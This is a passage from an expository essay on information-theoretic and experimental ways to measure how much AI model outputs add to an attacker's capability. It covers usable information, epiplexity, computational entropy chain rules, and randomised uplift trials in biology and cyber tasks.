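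If a designer instead pretends that the attacker knows nothing about the factors and counts the digits he has yet to learn, the count will ignore what he can calculate. Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 that someone who knows the product and the first half of one factor's binary digits can quickly find the rest. The designer would still count about 500 binary digits as missing, although the attacker could calculate them all.

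The objection applies to the proofs of Glukhov and colleagues, which assume an attacker who updates his beliefs perfectly and so cannot be unsure of anything that follows from what he already knows. It applies only partly to their experiments, because the attackers there were small language models with limited abilities.

### Counting only what an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal attacker with a limited one. They choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer can use, such as linear models or neural networks of a certain size. Each predictor $f$ gives a probability $f(x \mid y)$ to every secret $x$ after output $y$. The best predictor in the family determines how much uncertainty remains:

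$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{f(X \mid Y)}\right]$$

Usable information is the amount by which the output lowers this score:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \to X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(X)$ is the best score without any output. If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

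Processing an output can never increase its mutual information with a secret, but it can increase the usable information about the secret. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which is almost useless to someone who cannot break the encryption. Decrypting the message makes its contents usable.

The exclusive-or example shows the same effect with two bits. Suppose an observer can weigh each output separately but cannot check whether the two match. The pair then gives him no usable information about the secret bit, although the pair and the secret have 1 bit of mutual information. If a chatbot tells him that the outputs match, he gains 1 bit of usable information. The reply adds no mutual information because it follows from the outputs he already had.

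Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information, for which a trained decoder gives only a lower bound. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the family of predictors is simple enough, an estimate of usable information from a large sample is unlikely to be far above or below the true value. But the result covers only observers who use predictors from that family.

Limits on what many outputs reveal together are a greater problem. Suppose a system releases an encrypted one-gigabyte database of random data, and later the 256-bit key. An observer who can decrypt the data with the key, but can't break the encryption, gets practically no usable information about the contents from either output alone, but 8 billion bits from both together. The key therefore adds far more than 256 bits of usable information, so counting possible outputs does not limit usable information as it limits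 the standard measures.

The family of predictors must also be chosen carefully. A predictor given the 617-digit product could assign a probability of 1 to the pair of primes that multiply to it, and zero to every other pair. It can score any proposed pair with simple arithmetic, and its own score is perfect, but it cannot produce the factors. If the definition required only quick scoring, the factors would count as already known.

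### Information that computation creates

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, avoid this problem by considering only programs that can both score a possible value and produce random examples within a time limit $T$. They then look for the shortest description of some data. It consists of a program $P$ and the bits needed to specify the data once we have the program:

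$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

The length of the best program, $|P^*|$, is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure an observer with this time limit can learn. The length of the rest of the description is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures how random the data still looks to that observer.

Finzi and colleagues tested the difference with cellular automata, in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. The starting row and the rule determine the result, so its Shannon entropy given both is zero. The models quickly learned a simple rule, made no progress on a second whose results looked random, and kept improving on a third with complex but partly predictable patterns. The third rule had the highest epiplexity.

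*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to a simulator of financial crises. A risk model can learn from the simulated prices even though they follow from the simulator's code. If the learner also receives the code, the epiplexity of the prices can collapse. By the same reasoning, an AI model's answer may add little if a practical recipe is already public, but a great deal if public sources contain only facts from which an expert could eventually derive one.

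Epiplexity does not provide a leakage limit, however. It measures all the structure an observer can learn, whether or not it bears on a particular task, so a chess manual and a weapons manual could score the same. It also lacks the chain rule that made mutual information easy to add up. The order of the outputs matters, because a product is easy to predict from its two prime factors but the factors are hard to predict from the product. Finzi and colleagues prove that if certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers believe, time-bounded entropy adds up to different totals in the two orders. In one of their experiments, a language model learned to predict a calculation's result almost perfectly but remained worse than the theoretical optimum at recovering the starting point.

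### What a leaked bit costs

For attackers with limited computing power, cryptographers usually use HILL entropy, named after Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby. A secret has $k$ bits of HILL entropy if no program of size $s$ can distinguish it from something with $k$ bits of min-entropy with more than a small advantage ε. For example, a secure generator can stretch a 256-bit random number into a million bits. The result has at most 256 bits of min-entropy but can have about a million bits of HILL entropy, because no practical program can tell it from a million coin tosses.

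The guarantee has both a quantity, $k$, and a quality, which depends on $s$ and ε. Pietrzak and Skórski, in *The Chain Rule for HILL Pseudoentropy, Revisited*, prove a rule for what happens when $m$ bits leak. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

$$k' = k - m, \qquad s' \approx \frac{s\,\varepsilon^2}{2^m}, \qquad \varepsilon' \approx \varepsilon$$

Each leaked bit therefore lowers the entropy by one bit and halves the size of the attacking program that the guarantee covers. The size halves because an attacker who lacks the $m$ leaked bits may be able to try all $2^m$ possibilities, so ruling out a small attack that uses the bits requires ruling out a much larger one that doesn't. In other versions of the rule, the program size shrinks less, but each leaked bit doubles the attacker's possible advantage.

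Pietrzak and Skórski give an example based on AES-256, a standard encryption method. They assume that, before any leak, a program of size $2^{201}$ has an advantage of at most $2^{-55}$. After 46 bits leak, their rule guarantees the same limit only against programs of size about $2^{45}$, or 35 trillion basic operations, which ordinary computers can run. Three of the earlier rules they compare give no guarantee with these starting values. The weak result may reflect the method of proof rather than an actual attack, since someone who knows 46 bits of the key still has $2^{210}$ keys to try. But 46 bits is only 46 yes-or-no answers, and a 100-token reply can carry 1,661 bits, far too many for this rule to give any guarantee.

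Keeping a running total is harder still. Skórski (2013), in *Modulus Computational Entropy*, explains that the entropy left after earlier outputs can fall dramatically when just one more bit leaks. Krenn and colleagues had found a counterexample to the expected rule, showing that under the usual definitions the quality of the guarantee has to fall exponentially with the length of all the earlier outputs, not just the latest one. Skórski restores a rule that counts only the new output by using a stricter definition of entropy, which is satisfied, for instance, when the leakage is short or the entropy is almost as high as possible.

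HILL entropy also gives the wrong result for factoring. Once the product is public, a program can easily distinguish the right factors from random numbers by multiplying them. Their HILL entropy is therefore practically zero, although nobody can find them. The same would be true of any hazardous answer that is hard to discover but easy to check.

Unpredictability entropy does handle this case, because it depends only on the chance that a program of limited size produces the right answer. Pietrzak and Skórski note that its chain rule is well known and very easy to prove. Suppose an attacker asks $n$ yes-or-no questions and then succeeds with probability $p$. Someone without the model could carry out the same attack and toss a coin for each answer. All the tosses match the answers the model would have given with probability $2^{-n}$, so he succeeds with a probability of at least $p/2^n$. This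 gives

$$P(\text{success with } n \text{ answers}) \le 2^n \times P(\text{success without the model})$$

where both attackers have the same computing power and the one without the model uses his best strategy. The limit holds for adaptive questions and for answers that share hidden randomness. If the best feasible attack without the model works one time in a million, ten yes-or-no answers can raise the chance to at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%.

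The number of possible answers therefore limits how much a model can multiply a real attacker's chance of success, even when the answer follows from public facts. A useful guarantee, however, also requires knowing the attacker's chance without the model. Decades of failed attempts provide evidence of that chance for factoring, but most hazardous tasks have no comparable evidence. For free-text replies, the possible multiplier is also so large that the limit rules out nothing.

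### Trials with people

Researchers can instead measure a model's help directly by giving some people access to it and comparing their success with that of people without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The novices worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

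Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so this result is compatible with anything from substantial harm to substantial help. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and at the success rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

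The individual tasks gave slightly more evidence of a benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, they combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

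The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on biology questions and programming problems, with models from the same period. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a more skilled user might have gained more.

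Hong and colleagues do not use the language of information flow, but their ratio resembles g-leakage, with a gain of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Taking base-2 logarithms puts the results on the same scale:

| Comparison | Success with AI divided by success without | 95% interval | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core laboratory tasks, observed (Hong and colleagues) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | −0.34 bits |
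| Core laboratory tasks, estimated by the model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 0.40 bits |
| Typical laboratory task, estimated by the model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 0.51 bits |
| Computer-based tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 | 2.06 bits |

The ratio accounts for public knowledge in a way the standard measures do not. Both groups could search the internet, so the ratio measures what AI added to the facts people could already find and use. It also covers many outputs at once, so the researchers did not have to add up the leakage from each reply. The AI group averaged 23 prompts a day, or about 850 over the 37 sessions that participants typically attended.

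For an ideal attacker, the ratio could never fall below 1, because he could ignore any reply that didn't help. Real people can believe bad advice, so their ratio can. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a similar effect in usable information, which can be negative for a single input when a model would have predicted better without that input. In the laboratory, the models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

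If nobody succeeds without the model, as with the 617-digit number, the ratio is infinite even if the model helps only one person in a thousand. Additive leakage avoids this problem, so a trial should also report the difference in success rates, which was −1.4 percentage points for the core tasks.

A larger ratio does not translate directly into danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold gain in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

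A trial gives an estimate for particular people and models, not a limit on what later models can do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the tasks, and used models that developers have since replaced. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examines the participants' conversations and finds that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

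That comparison tested advice, not whether novices could carry it out. No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Trials in other fields also lag behind model releases. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 people that ended in January 2026, but the models it lists, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all date from 2025.
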